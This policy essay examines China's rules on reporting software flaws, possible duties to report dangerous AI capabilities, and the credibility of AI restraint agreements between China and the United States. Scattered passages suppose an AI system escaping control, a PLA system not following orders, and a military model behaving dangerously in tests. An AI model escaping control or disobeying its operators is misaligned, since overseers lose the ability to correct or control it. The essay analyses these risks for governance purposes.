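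For many targets it would be longer, because customers are slow to install patches. Internetua's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a summary of a ChinaTalk essay by the journalist Chang Che, gives figures for a recent flaw in PHP, the language behind most websites. A week after the flaw became public, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%.

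### The Ministry of State Security's access

Cary and Del Rosso's most important finding is that CNCERT's partners in the fifth step include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The partners also include a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence, and Beijing Topsec, a PLA contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed this route from the regulation, the database's charter and lists of its partners.

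This is strong evidence that an intelligence office can receive flaws that companies reported for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that the office has used them. Cary and Del Rosso argue, probably rightly, that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent to ignore such material, but they do not trace any flaw from MIIT's database to an attack.

The ministry also had its own supply of software flaws before 2021. It runs a separate database, and the companies that support it must submit a minimum number of flaws each year to keep their status. By 2023 there were 151 of these companies, up from 15 in 2016. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the companies employ at least 1,190 flaw researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. No outsider has counted the actual submissions.

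The evidence that the ministry has misused this older database is stronger. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found a statistical pattern suggesting that the ministry delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. The ministry then deleted the historical data from its website. This precedent makes abuse of the newer system easier to believe, but it also means Chinese hackers had a good source of flaws before any company had to report them to MIIT.

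The 2021 regulation extended the reporting rules to flaws that companies find in their own products or hear about from outside researchers. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China's rules give the state first access to unknown flaws, and that the rules, contests and private contractors together probably sustain one of the world's largest stocks of them.

### Log4j and Alibaba Cloud

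In late 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. Chen told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November. MIIT heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it.

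The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, noted at the time that MIIT had made no public statement. The legal basis for the punishment is also unclear. Because Log4j belonged to Apache, Duan and Xie read the regulation as requiring Alibaba Cloud to report the flaw only if it also affected products that Alibaba Cloud supplied. The ministry may have punished the company for not doing something that the regulation only encouraged. If so, other companies would have learned to report flaws even when they were unsure they had to.

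The case supports the claim that MIIT wants early reports and will penalise companies that don't provide them, but it shows almost nothing about what the ministry does with the reports. The critical Log4j flaw became public around 9 December. A Chinese company had known about it for two weeks, yet the agency responsible for protecting Chinese networks learned of it no sooner than everyone else, which would have angered even a ministry with no interest in hacking.

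### Whether Chinese attacks increased

Microsoft came closest to a causal claim. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the company's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* found that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists) and called the increase a "likely" result of the regulation.

The timing fits, but the regulation had been in force for less than a year. Cary and Del Rosso concede that this is too short to establish a trend, although their conclusion treats the increase as a sign that hackers were using the reports. Several other changes could have produced the same rise:

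- From 2017 the police ministry kept Chinese researchers away from foreign hacking contests, where they had been revealing valuable flaws, and China set up contests of its own.
- Cary (2021), in *Robot Hacking Games*, describes government-backed competitions to automate the discovery, patching and exploitation of flaws.
- War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* attributes much of China's success in finding American weaknesses to a small pool of elite civilian hackers.

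A more convincing test would compare Chinese zero-day attacks on products whose makers report to MIIT with those on similar products whose makers do not. If the regulation caused the increase, attacks should have risen more against the first group. Cary and Del Rosso do not make this comparison. Their evidence establishes that reported flaws have a route to the intelligence services, and it is reasonable to suspect that the services use it, but the size of any effect on attacks is unknown.

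Chinese hackers also succeed without secret reports. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that they exploited a critical flaw called React2Shell within a day.

### The case for the rule

The regulation's stated aim is defensive. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarises it as timely patching, reasonable publication and guidance for users. Much of the text fits that aim, including the requirements that suppliers keep a channel open for reports and warn customers. Security researchers in many countries also wait for a patch before publishing, and Google's Project Zero usually gives developers 90 days.

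Cary and Del Rosso offer a better defence of the rules than the official one. If China's security companies can see flaws as soon as suppliers report them, they can program their products to detect attacks before a patch is ready. American security companies often learn of a flaw only when it gets a public identification number or when someone attacks a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese companies have this access, but they think it would be a significant advantage. MIIT also runs a team that helps app developers fix flaws, which could raise standards among companies with poor security.

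They are more sceptical about patching. They argue that a government can do little with the information in the nine days between report and patch, which makes them wonder about China's motives. This argument also weakens their own case, since spies have the same nine days. But an attacker needs to break into only a few valuable targets, while a defender has to protect everyone.

The results for industrial control systems are harder to reconcile with the official aim. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT were telling manufacturers about the flaws it received, they should have issued patches, and CNCERT should have published the flaws after a delay. Cary and Del Rosso infer that MIIT was not doing so. One foreign company told them it submitted its own flaws but got no reports in return, while reports from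 China about its products fell sharply. This is only one company's account, and the drop in publication may partly reflect CNCERT's new need to wait for patches. Still, a system that worked mainly for defence should have sent the company more reports about its own products.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

American intelligence agencies also keep software flaws secret. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been buying them from hackers. The agency could leave a flaw unpatched if it believed only the United States knew about and could use it, an approach called "nobody but us".

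The US government makes these choices through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Intelligence, military and civilian agencies review flaws that the government has found or bought and decide whether to tell the supplier or keep them for operations. The NSA has a stake in both outcomes. The charter favours disclosure but allows exceptions, and because the deliberations are secret, outsiders cannot check how often the agencies choose disclosure.

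The important difference is that China requires suppliers to report flaws to the government, while the American process applies only to flaws the government already has. Cary and Del Rosso note that the United States has no general power to make companies or researchers report them. China has also published no comparable procedure for deciding which flaws its agencies may exploit. American agencies might well like a larger supply. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes a newer Atlantic Council report arguing that the United States must strengthen its own pipeline to stay competitive.

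### Reporting dangerous AI

A duty to report dangerous AI capabilities would create the same conflict. Suppose a Chinese lab found that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks without help. A safety regulator would want to know so it could delay the release or require safeguards. A PLA cyber unit, like the one that sought DeepSeek for attack training on a cyber range, would want to know which lab to approach. If the report went to MIIT, it would reach a ministry that also supervises the arms industry.

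A capability report could reveal less than a flaw report. Technical details of a flaw may be enough to build an attack, whereas a test score is useless for hacking without the model. If the lab has already published the weights, the PLA can run its own tests and would learn little from the report. The military would gain most from reports on unreleased models. A safety regulator also needs those reports most, because the 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover models until a company offers them to the public.

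Military interest in a reported AI capability could last much longer than interest in a reported software flaw, because a patch eventually makes the flaw useless, while a model keeps its abilities for as long as someone has the weights.

Reporting could also discourage testing. A lab that wanted to avoid working with the PLA might not look for capabilities it would have to disclose, though one seeking military contracts might be glad to advertise them. But without any reports, officials would find it hard to enforce a limit on AI development. A safer design would send test results, without attack methods or weights, to an agency that has no role in hacking or weapons, and forbid that agency from sharing them. The 2021 regulation instead requires MIIT to share the flaw reports it receives with the police ministry and CNCERT.

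Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called in September 2026 for the rapid creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). An intelligence ministry has legitimate reasons to worry about AI, including foreign espionage, and Chen's call does not show that the ministry wants to exploit safety reports. But if the ministry helps run the system, it may well see those reports.

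No 2026 Chinese rule specifically on reporting software flaws found by AI has come to light, although foreign observers could have missed a notice published only in Chinese. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the 2021 regulation is still in force. A supplier's duty to report does not appear to depend on whether a person or a machine found the flaw. The nearest new measure is the October draft of export controls, which would restrict vulnerability discovery, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). However, the draft covers exports and creates no duty to report flaws within China.

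AI is likely to increase the number of reports. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that a new model had found 3,432 flaws and that the government had confirmed 105 of them, according to *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). In 2017, the company's chief executive called software flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China.

More reports may not give the intelligence services a lasting advantage. Chang Che argues that AI undermines the hoarding of flaws because other people's models can find the same ones. Nicole Perlroth, a journalist who has studied the trade in hacking tools, told Che that a model might find for $450 what governments once paid millions for. If they are right, secret flaws will lose value faster and quick patching will matter more, which would strengthen the defensive case for early reporting. A report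 on an unreleased AI model could stay valuable for longer, at least until another lab built a model with the same abilities.

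## When a self-regulating state's promise of restraint can be believed

Beijing could order its hackers never to use the safety reports that AI labs file. The labs and foreign governments would have to decide whether to trust that the order would be followed, since the state that gave it would also gain from breaking it. A promise to limit frontier AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Social scientists call a commitment credible when others can believe it because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. They developed the theory to explain inflation, royal debts and military threats, and most of it applies to AI with some adjustments.

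### Sincere promises that fail later

A government can make a promise in good faith and still have good reason to break it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use the example of a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build there anyway and the government pays for the dams.

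Patents have the same structure. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would cancel the patent.

The governments in these examples go wrong even if they weigh the whole future correctly at every step, because they take past decisions as given and ignore that people made those decisions by guessing what the government would do later. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that takes the later choice away, such as a law against building on the flood plain.

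Suppose China and the United States agree to stop training models above a certain size. Each wants the other to stop and may sincerely intend to stop too. But the temptation to cheat is greatest when the agreement is working, because once the other side has shut down its largest training runs, a secret run could bring a clear lead instead of a small edge in an open race. Unlike the homeowners on the flood plain, who were happy that the government broke its word, a deceived rival would want to retaliate, and fear of that can help hold an agreement together.

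### Why reputation is not enough

A ruler strong enough to break any promise may struggle to find lenders. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) write that such a ruler can become credible either by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting constraints that prevent breaking them. They think rulers have very rarely managed the first.

A ruler has reason to protect a good reputation only while he values future loans more than today's money. In a war that threatens the regime's survival, he cares much less about future loans, and default becomes attractive. Reputation can also fail to restrain a ruler who finds another source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating in England on a larger scale.

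North and Weingast's main case is seventeenth-century England. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, supposedly for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth to lose, and the judges no longer depended on the king. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which suggests lenders had begun to trust the state.

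Historians dispute the details. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. The article defends the idea of a turning point but credits different reforms. The argument about reputation under threat does not depend on which side is right.

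That argument applies well to China. In a crisis over Taiwan, the leadership might care little about how a breach would affect its standing ten years later, and would value military AI more than ever. Edward's behaviour would also have a modern parallel if Chinese labs could get all the chips they needed at home, because a foreign threat to cut off supplies would then lose its force.

China also has no equivalent of the English Parliament after 1688, because no Chinese body can refuse consent when the Politburo wants to change a promise. Writing a limit on frontier AI into Chinese law would not solve this by itself. North and Weingast say that a constitution has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that the main parties still have reasons to obey it after agreeing to it. Someone with power over the leadership would have to be worse off if the AI limit disappeared, and that party may have to be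 foreign.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) traces the modern interest in binding promises to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued during the Cold War that a state could make its threats more believable by tying its own hands. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through, and sink costs by paying at the start, for example by mobilising troops. Both are costly signals, which an insincere party would be unwilling to imitate.

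Beijing could tie its hands on AI by signing an agreement that lets its trading partners impose heavy sanctions after a breach. It could sink costs by dismantling a military computing centre.

Dismantling the centre is evidence of what the leadership wants now, but it does little to deter a later breach, because the money is gone whether or not China keeps its word. Sanctions that take effect after a breach do change that later choice. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon's article. The distinction matters here because a state could send a convincing signal one year and still break its promise a few years later, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's model.

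A state that ties its hands may later want the freedom it gave up if the other side cheats or the technology changes. A state's reluctance to accept automatic penalties is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

### Would anyone in China punish a broken promise?

Fearon's tied hands depend on a domestic audience that punishes leaders for backing down. Targets seem to have taken threats from one-party states as seriously as threats from democracies, although scholars long assumed that democracies had an advantage because voters can remove a leader. In military disputes from 1946 to 1999, when a one-party regime threatened or used force, the estimated chance that its target would respond militarily was about 27%, the same as for a democracy. For regimes built around one person, it was 48%. One possible reason is that senior officials in one-party states, like those who removed Nikita Khrushchev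 in 1964, could oust a leader whose bluff failed.

The threat of being removed by officials can make a leader's promise believable only if the officials are able to organise against the leader, they dislike a leader who backs down, and foreigners can see that removal is possible.

China is a one-party state, but Xi has weakened the first condition. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that Xi has removed five of the six generals on the Central Military Commission since 2022. Across countries, a military purge in the previous three years makes a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13% less likely. Johnson (2026), in *Late Stalinism in Beijing*, argues that military command now rests with Xi alone. If so, the 48% figure may better indicate how foreigners would judge Xi's promises.

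Foreigners would also struggle to see any resistance that remained. China Leadership Monitor calls elite military decision-making in China "the ultimate black box". Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, expects the purges to lead to a major succession crisis, and a new leader might not feel bound by a promise that rested on Xi's authority alone.

Ordinary citizens can penalize leaders to some extent. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* describes two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, or vague, empty threats. Leaders may also be able to soften public anger. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) describes a survey experiment about a conflict with Japan, which found that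 accepting United Nations mediation or stressing China's peaceful identity might help a leader de-escalate.

All this research concerns threats, not promises of restraint. A nationalist public may punish a leader who looks weak towards Japan, but it is much less likely to punish one who secretly built a better AI system than a treaty with the United States allowed, and some people would applaud. The officials who knew about the secret programme would mostly be those who benefited from it. Even if Chinese leaders are punished at home for empty threats, they would probably face little domestic punishment for breaking a promise of restraint, so most of the penalty would have to come from abroad.

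### A condition for keeping the promise

Four quantities decide whether a state that thinks only of its own interests will keep a promise not to build something:

- G is the gain it expects from a secret breach, including military, commercial and political benefits.
- p is the probability that others will detect the breach.
- L is the loss it will suffer if they do, such as sanctions or a rival's return to unrestricted development.
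- R is the harm that the state expects to suffer from its own unsafe AI as a result of the breach, whether or not anyone finds out.

The promise is credible when pL + R is at least G, meaning that the state's expected loss from cheating is at least as large as its gain. The probability of detection, p, must therefore be at least (G − R)/L.

The numbers below are invented. They have no natural unit, and only their sizes relative to one another matter.

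| Situation | G | L | R | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Fusion raises the gain from a breach | 14 | 20 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Leaders then come to fear loss of control | 14 | 20 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Fusion, little fear, and a crisis that halves the weight of later penalties | 14 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |

In the second row, fusion makes the promise harder to believe because the forbidden model would also strengthen the army. In the third, the gain is just as large, but the leaders are so worried about the model that a 30% chance of detection is enough. The last row represents North and Weingast's ruler at war. The required chance of detection is above 100%, so even perfect inspection would not make the agreement credible.

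A larger penalty, like better inspection, can offset a larger gain. In the second row, raising L from 20 to 30 would bring the required probability back to 0.4. But a penalty deters only if the state believes that other governments will impose it, and those that depend on Chinese trade might hesitate.

The relevant probability is the chance that inspectors detect a breach before the state benefits from it, so a longer project gives them more opportunities. If they have an independent 20% chance each year, they have about a 59% chance of catching a four-year project. Their chance of catching a four-month project is far lower. Faster AI progress could therefore weaken an agreement by shortening such projects, even if the inspectors were as good as before.

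R reflects how dangerous Chinese leaders believe their own model would be, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. It excludes any danger that would exist even if they didn't build the model. For example, if they fear that an American AI system will escape control, that fear gives them a reason to want an agreement but no reason to keep their own side of it.

The inequality also treats a state as a single decision-maker, although a ministry or a general might breach an agreement without permission. Outsiders cannot observe G or R, so they have to judge both from what the state does.

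### How much a signal should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief after new evidence. Evidence is informative to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than the other. If a sincere state would take some step 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, a sincere state is 1.5 times as likely to take it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a foreign government sees a 0.3 probability that China sincerely intends to limit AI. The odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. If China takes a step that a sincere state is 1.5 times as likely to take as an insincere one, the odds rise to 0.64 and the probability to 0.39. If a sincere state is ten times as likely to take the step, the odds rise to about 4.3 and the probability to 0.81.

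A speech in favour of human control is weak evidence that a promise of restraint is sincere. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Xi gave AI safety one of the four main parts of a July 2026 conference address. An insincere government could easily have done the same, because a speech requires giving up almost nothing. Letting foreign inspectors watch the PLA shut down a large training run might raise the odds of sincerity by a factor of ten or more.

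Repeating a weak signal such as a speech adds little after the first, because a government that gives one insincere speech will readily give five more. Six independent steps that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by 11, more than the single strong step, but six speeches are not independent.

The absence of a strong signal is weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose that half of sincere states would admit inspectors to a military data centre, compared with 5% of insincere ones. A sincere state is then ten times as likely to admit them, but half of sincere states would still refuse, perhaps to protect secrets. A refusal should therefore lower the probability that a state is sincere from 0.3 to about 0.18, which is a real drop but far from proof of bad faith.

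Fusion complicates these estimates because many Chinese safety measures, such as the chatbot rules and the draft export controls, would suit the state anyway. A sincere government and an insincere one might both adopt them, so they should barely change anyone's estimate. A cap on training is different because it would also limit the PLA, which makes it a stronger signal in China than in a country whose army built all its own AI.

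### The case against the dual role

The simplest objection to the dual role is that it increases the state's gain from cheating. When one general-purpose model can help with weapons, policing and exports, a secret training run serves several parts of the state, and each has a reason to support it or keep quiet about it. If civilian and military technology were separate, the civilian ministries would gain little from a breach by the army and might object to the risk of sanctions.

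Fusion also removes people who might have enforced the promise. If an MIIT official discovered a forbidden project, the official's colleagues might have an interest in it, and the leaders who received the report might have ordered the project. A lab that wanted to refuse such work would have to defy the state it depends on.

China lacks independent courts, a free press and an effective legislature because of Party rule, and would lack them even if it had never joined its civilian and defence economies. Fusion adds a financial or military interest for the ministries and companies that might otherwise have resisted quietly from inside. This affects enforcement less than the usual account implies, and fusion probably damages credibility more through G.

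Sudduth expects Xi to receive filtered information because officers are unlikely to bring him bad news. If a military model behaved dangerously in a test, the people responsible might hide the result to protect their careers. Xi would then underestimate R and be more willing to breach an agreement than a well-informed leader.

### The case for it

Defenders of the dual role can argue that a state's control over its labs makes its promise of restraint more credible, because a government that sincerely wants to stop frontier training has to make its labs obey. The Chinese authorities have the means to do so, whereas a weaker government might make the same promise sincerely and fail to carry it out.

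The inequality covers only whether leaders want to keep their word, but successful restraint also depends on their control over those who must carry it out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leadership is sincere with probability 0.39 and that a sincere order succeeds 60% of the time. The chance of sincere and successful restraint is then about 0.23. Stronger central control that raised the success rate to 90% would raise that chance to 0.35, a gain of 0.12. If the probability of sincerity were 0.81, the same improvement would add 0.24. Stronger control therefore benefits outsiders most when they already have good reasons to trust the leadership. It would also help an insincere leadership hide a breach.

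The other main argument is that fusion exposes the state to the harm when a model fails. In an ordinary economy, the failure of a private lab's model may hurt customers but leave the army unaffected. A party-state that puts similar models into command systems, police databases and government offices could lose control of them. Few things should worry the Party more than a system inside the PLA that does not follow orders. A leadership that understood this would have a high R.

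This is a serious argument, but exposure and gain tend to rise together. A state could lower R by training a forbidden model and keeping it away from anything important, but it would then give up much of the military advantage. With p and L unchanged, fusion makes a promise more credible only if it adds more to R than to G. The invented example meets this condition because R rises by 6 and G by 4. This may not hold in practice, because the military benefits of a better model are easy to imagine, while many officials still see loss of control as hypothetical.

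Fear can also lead a state away from restraint. Leaders who worry about losing control may put more of their best engineers on the problem, conclude that they have solved it, and continue the training run. High concern for safety raises R only while the leaders doubt that they can manage the risk.

### The United States has a dual role too

The American government also regulates frontier AI, buys it and expects military power from it. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues describe that government as both provider and arbiter of commercial contracts, especially where national security is involved. The main difference they see is that American industrial strategy runs through a few large private companies, while the Chinese state coordinates a wider field and holds shares in parts of it.

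The main civilian testing is done at NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier companies. An outsider who distrusts MIIT because it promotes the industry it regulates should have a similar but milder doubt about Commerce.

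Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives intelligence officials a larger role (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and the benchmarking process is classified. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

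The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the NSA and other agencies help to form. Because the NSA hacks foreign networks, the arrangement shares the main weakness of China's flaw-reporting rules. But the American scheme is voluntary, and the order calls for confidentiality and limits on how the government uses the models. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order therefore spares companies a Chinese-style filing system but gives the government no way to stop a dangerous release.

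Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary. A Chinese official could use it to estimate America's G with little guesswork.

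The memorandum also includes safeguards: agencies must test their systems, commanders remain accountable, and the government may not use AI for unlawful surveillance. The civil-liberties group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the language on rights as lip service. The memorandum also orders an update of the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, an update that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says could radically change the American approach. Neither June document limits the training of more capable models.

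### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute over military contracts provides the best evidence of what American institutions add. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop working with it.

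Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of them allows a company to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review its exclusion. In the other case, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Lin found that the evidence showed the department was punishing the company for criticising it in the press, which she called illegal retaliation.

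The appeals court, however, declined in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the split rulings meant that Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but not with the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at a May hearing questioned whether a court could second-guess the defence secretary's decision. In August a judge again ruled for Anthropic and blocked the Pentagon's blacklist. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the case in Washington was still open.

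No Chinese lab could expect to fight the PLA in public like this and win even a temporary order. The case therefore supports the view that American companies can resist their government in ways that Chinese companies can't. It is weaker evidence that the American government would keep a promise of restraint, because the judges were deciding how the Pentagon may treat a supplier. They did not forbid autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could still look for another company willing to accept its terms.

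The June memorandum also shows how the executive can respond to such resistance. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The first rule has a sensible military purpose, since soldiers need systems that work in battle. But together the rules make it riskier for a supplier to set its own limits.

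### What courts, Congress and the press can do

Courts do more to help detect a breach than to penalize it directly. A company or employee who can sue after retaliation has less to fear from speaking out, and a lawsuit can force officials to explain themselves. But this requires someone to have a right to sue, and the June order and the memorandum both say that they create no rights anyone can enforce against the government. If Washington used a similar document to promise Beijing that it would limit military AI, an American court probably could not enforce the promise.

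Congress could do more, because a statute would bind the president until Congress changed it. The Congressional Research Service lists proposals, including a House bill and a discussion draft, that would require testing some models before deployment. A promise that rests on a presidential document is easier to undo. The June memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on the same subject. This is a recent American example of the problem Kydland and Prescott described, caused here by a change of president.

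A legislature also can't be relied on to enforce a promise of restraint if it wants the same thing as the executive. Parliament made the English Crown's debts safer because its members and the people they represented stood to lose from default. Many members of Congress want faster progress on military AI, and some represent districts with defence contractors. They might help a president escape a limit on AI instead of enforcing it.

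Outsiders may also learn from the press what the government is doing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that Politico published a leaked draft of the June order on 22 May, 11 days before Trump signed a nearly identical text. Leaks are less dependable for military programmes, and the memorandum calls for a classified annex. The Chinese government could not count on American journalists to expose a breach, though they would be a better source than any Washington has in China.

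These institutions give the United States a higher p and probably a somewhat higher domestic L, but they do not lower G. They also make sincere restraint harder to carry out, because companies can challenge a limit in court and the next president can drop it. An American promise written only into an executive document would deserve much less trust than one backed by a statute, published tests and penalties that other countries could impose.

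Each country's credibility also affects the other's. Xiao complains that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat, and concedes that Beijing has not set out clear aims for the talks. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If Chinese leaders expect the Americans to cheat, a secret Chinese programme would have the added benefit of protecting China from falling behind. That could raise China's G from 10 to 14 even without fusion, and the same suspicion in Washington would raise America's G in the same way.

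## China's record of restricting firms and restricting itself

China's leaders have ordered companies to give up profitable activities, and they have promised other governments that China itself would show restraint. A purely self-interested state should keep such a promise when breaking it would gain little, or when foreigners would probably notice and punish the breach. Six cases since 1996 allow a rough test of this prediction. Companies or scientists had to give something up in three of them, and the party-state did in the other three. A seventh case, from October 2026, concerns an AI lab that weakened its own model.

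### Ant Group and the platform companies

In November 2020, Ant Group had to suspend what would have been the world's largest stock market listing, 48 hours before its debut. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) describes how the campaign against internet platforms then spread to e-commerce, ride-hailing and food delivery. The competition authority fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a combined $3.3 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York.

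Investors had valued Ant at $280 billion before the listing. Its July 2023 offer to buy back shares implied a value of $78.5 billion, according to Fortune (2023), a fall of 72%. *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) puts Alibaba's loss in market value since the Ant affair began at more than $600 billion. Estimates of losses across the whole sector range from just over $1 trillion (The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*) to roughly $2 trillion (the South China Morning Post, for the listed parents of 13 platform companies). Pandemic lockdowns and a weakening economy also pushed share prices down, so regulation did not cause all of these losses.

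Many foreign reports treated the campaign as revenge for a speech in which Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation. Chinese authorities cited breaches of the law. The central bank said it fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) in July 2023 for violating consumer protection, payments and anti-money-laundering rules. *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations* (Fan, 2023) reports that regulators said at the same time that they had dealt with most of the prominent problems in the platforms' financial businesses. Zhang partly supports the official account, on the grounds that the problems were real and other governments were also acting against large technology companies.

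The party-state gained growth and jobs from the platforms, but it also gained from restraining them. Zhang counts the regulators among the biggest winners, because the campaign greatly increased their power and prestige. The campaign also gave the government more leverage to push companies towards advanced technology. Shareholders, many of them foreign, bore most of the direct losses.

The leadership eased the campaign when the economy suffered. The Carnegie Endowment points out that growth of 8.4% in 2021 had made the economy seem able to withstand the campaign. Growth then fell to about 3% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. *Supervision set to guide platforms* (Fan, 2023) reports that the central bank's Party secretary called the work on 14 platforms "basically completed" in January 2023. The fine on Ant that July was less than the company's profit for a single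 quarter, and Alibaba's shares rose more than 6% on the news.

The reversal was partial. Chen and Liu quote Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who saw a permanently higher regulatory barrier for financial technology. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Beijing regulators summoned 12 large platforms in March 2026 in a drive against self-defeating competition.

In the 2022 article, Zhang suggested that the campaign had restored some balance between innovation and regulation, but by the later interview in The Strategist, Zhang saw few if any benefits and thought that it had entrenched the dominant companies. The case is therefore good evidence that Beijing can impose very large losses on its leading technology companies, but weaker evidence that it can do so usefully or for long.

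### Bitcoin miners and the 2021 ban

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to earn new coins by adding entries to the currency's shared ledger. This requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a mine resembles a small data centre. The mining ban is therefore the closest of the three cases to a limit on AI training.

A State Council committee called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining on 21 May 2021. Provinces with cheap power, including Inner Mongolia and Sichuan, shut down mining operations within weeks, and in September the planning agency and other central bodies ordered a nationwide phase-out. Officials mainly cited financial risk and mining's energy use at a time when China was trying to cut its carbon emissions.

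Giving up cryptocurrency mining was easy for the central government, because cryptocurrencies help people move money abroad despite China's capital controls and the central bank was promoting its own digital currency. Some local governments and power companies had more to lose, because miners bought hydropower that would otherwise have gone unsold.

Outsiders could follow the results through mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, used pool members' internet addresses to estimate where mining took place. By its estimates, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 and zero in July 2021, then rose to about 22% by that September.

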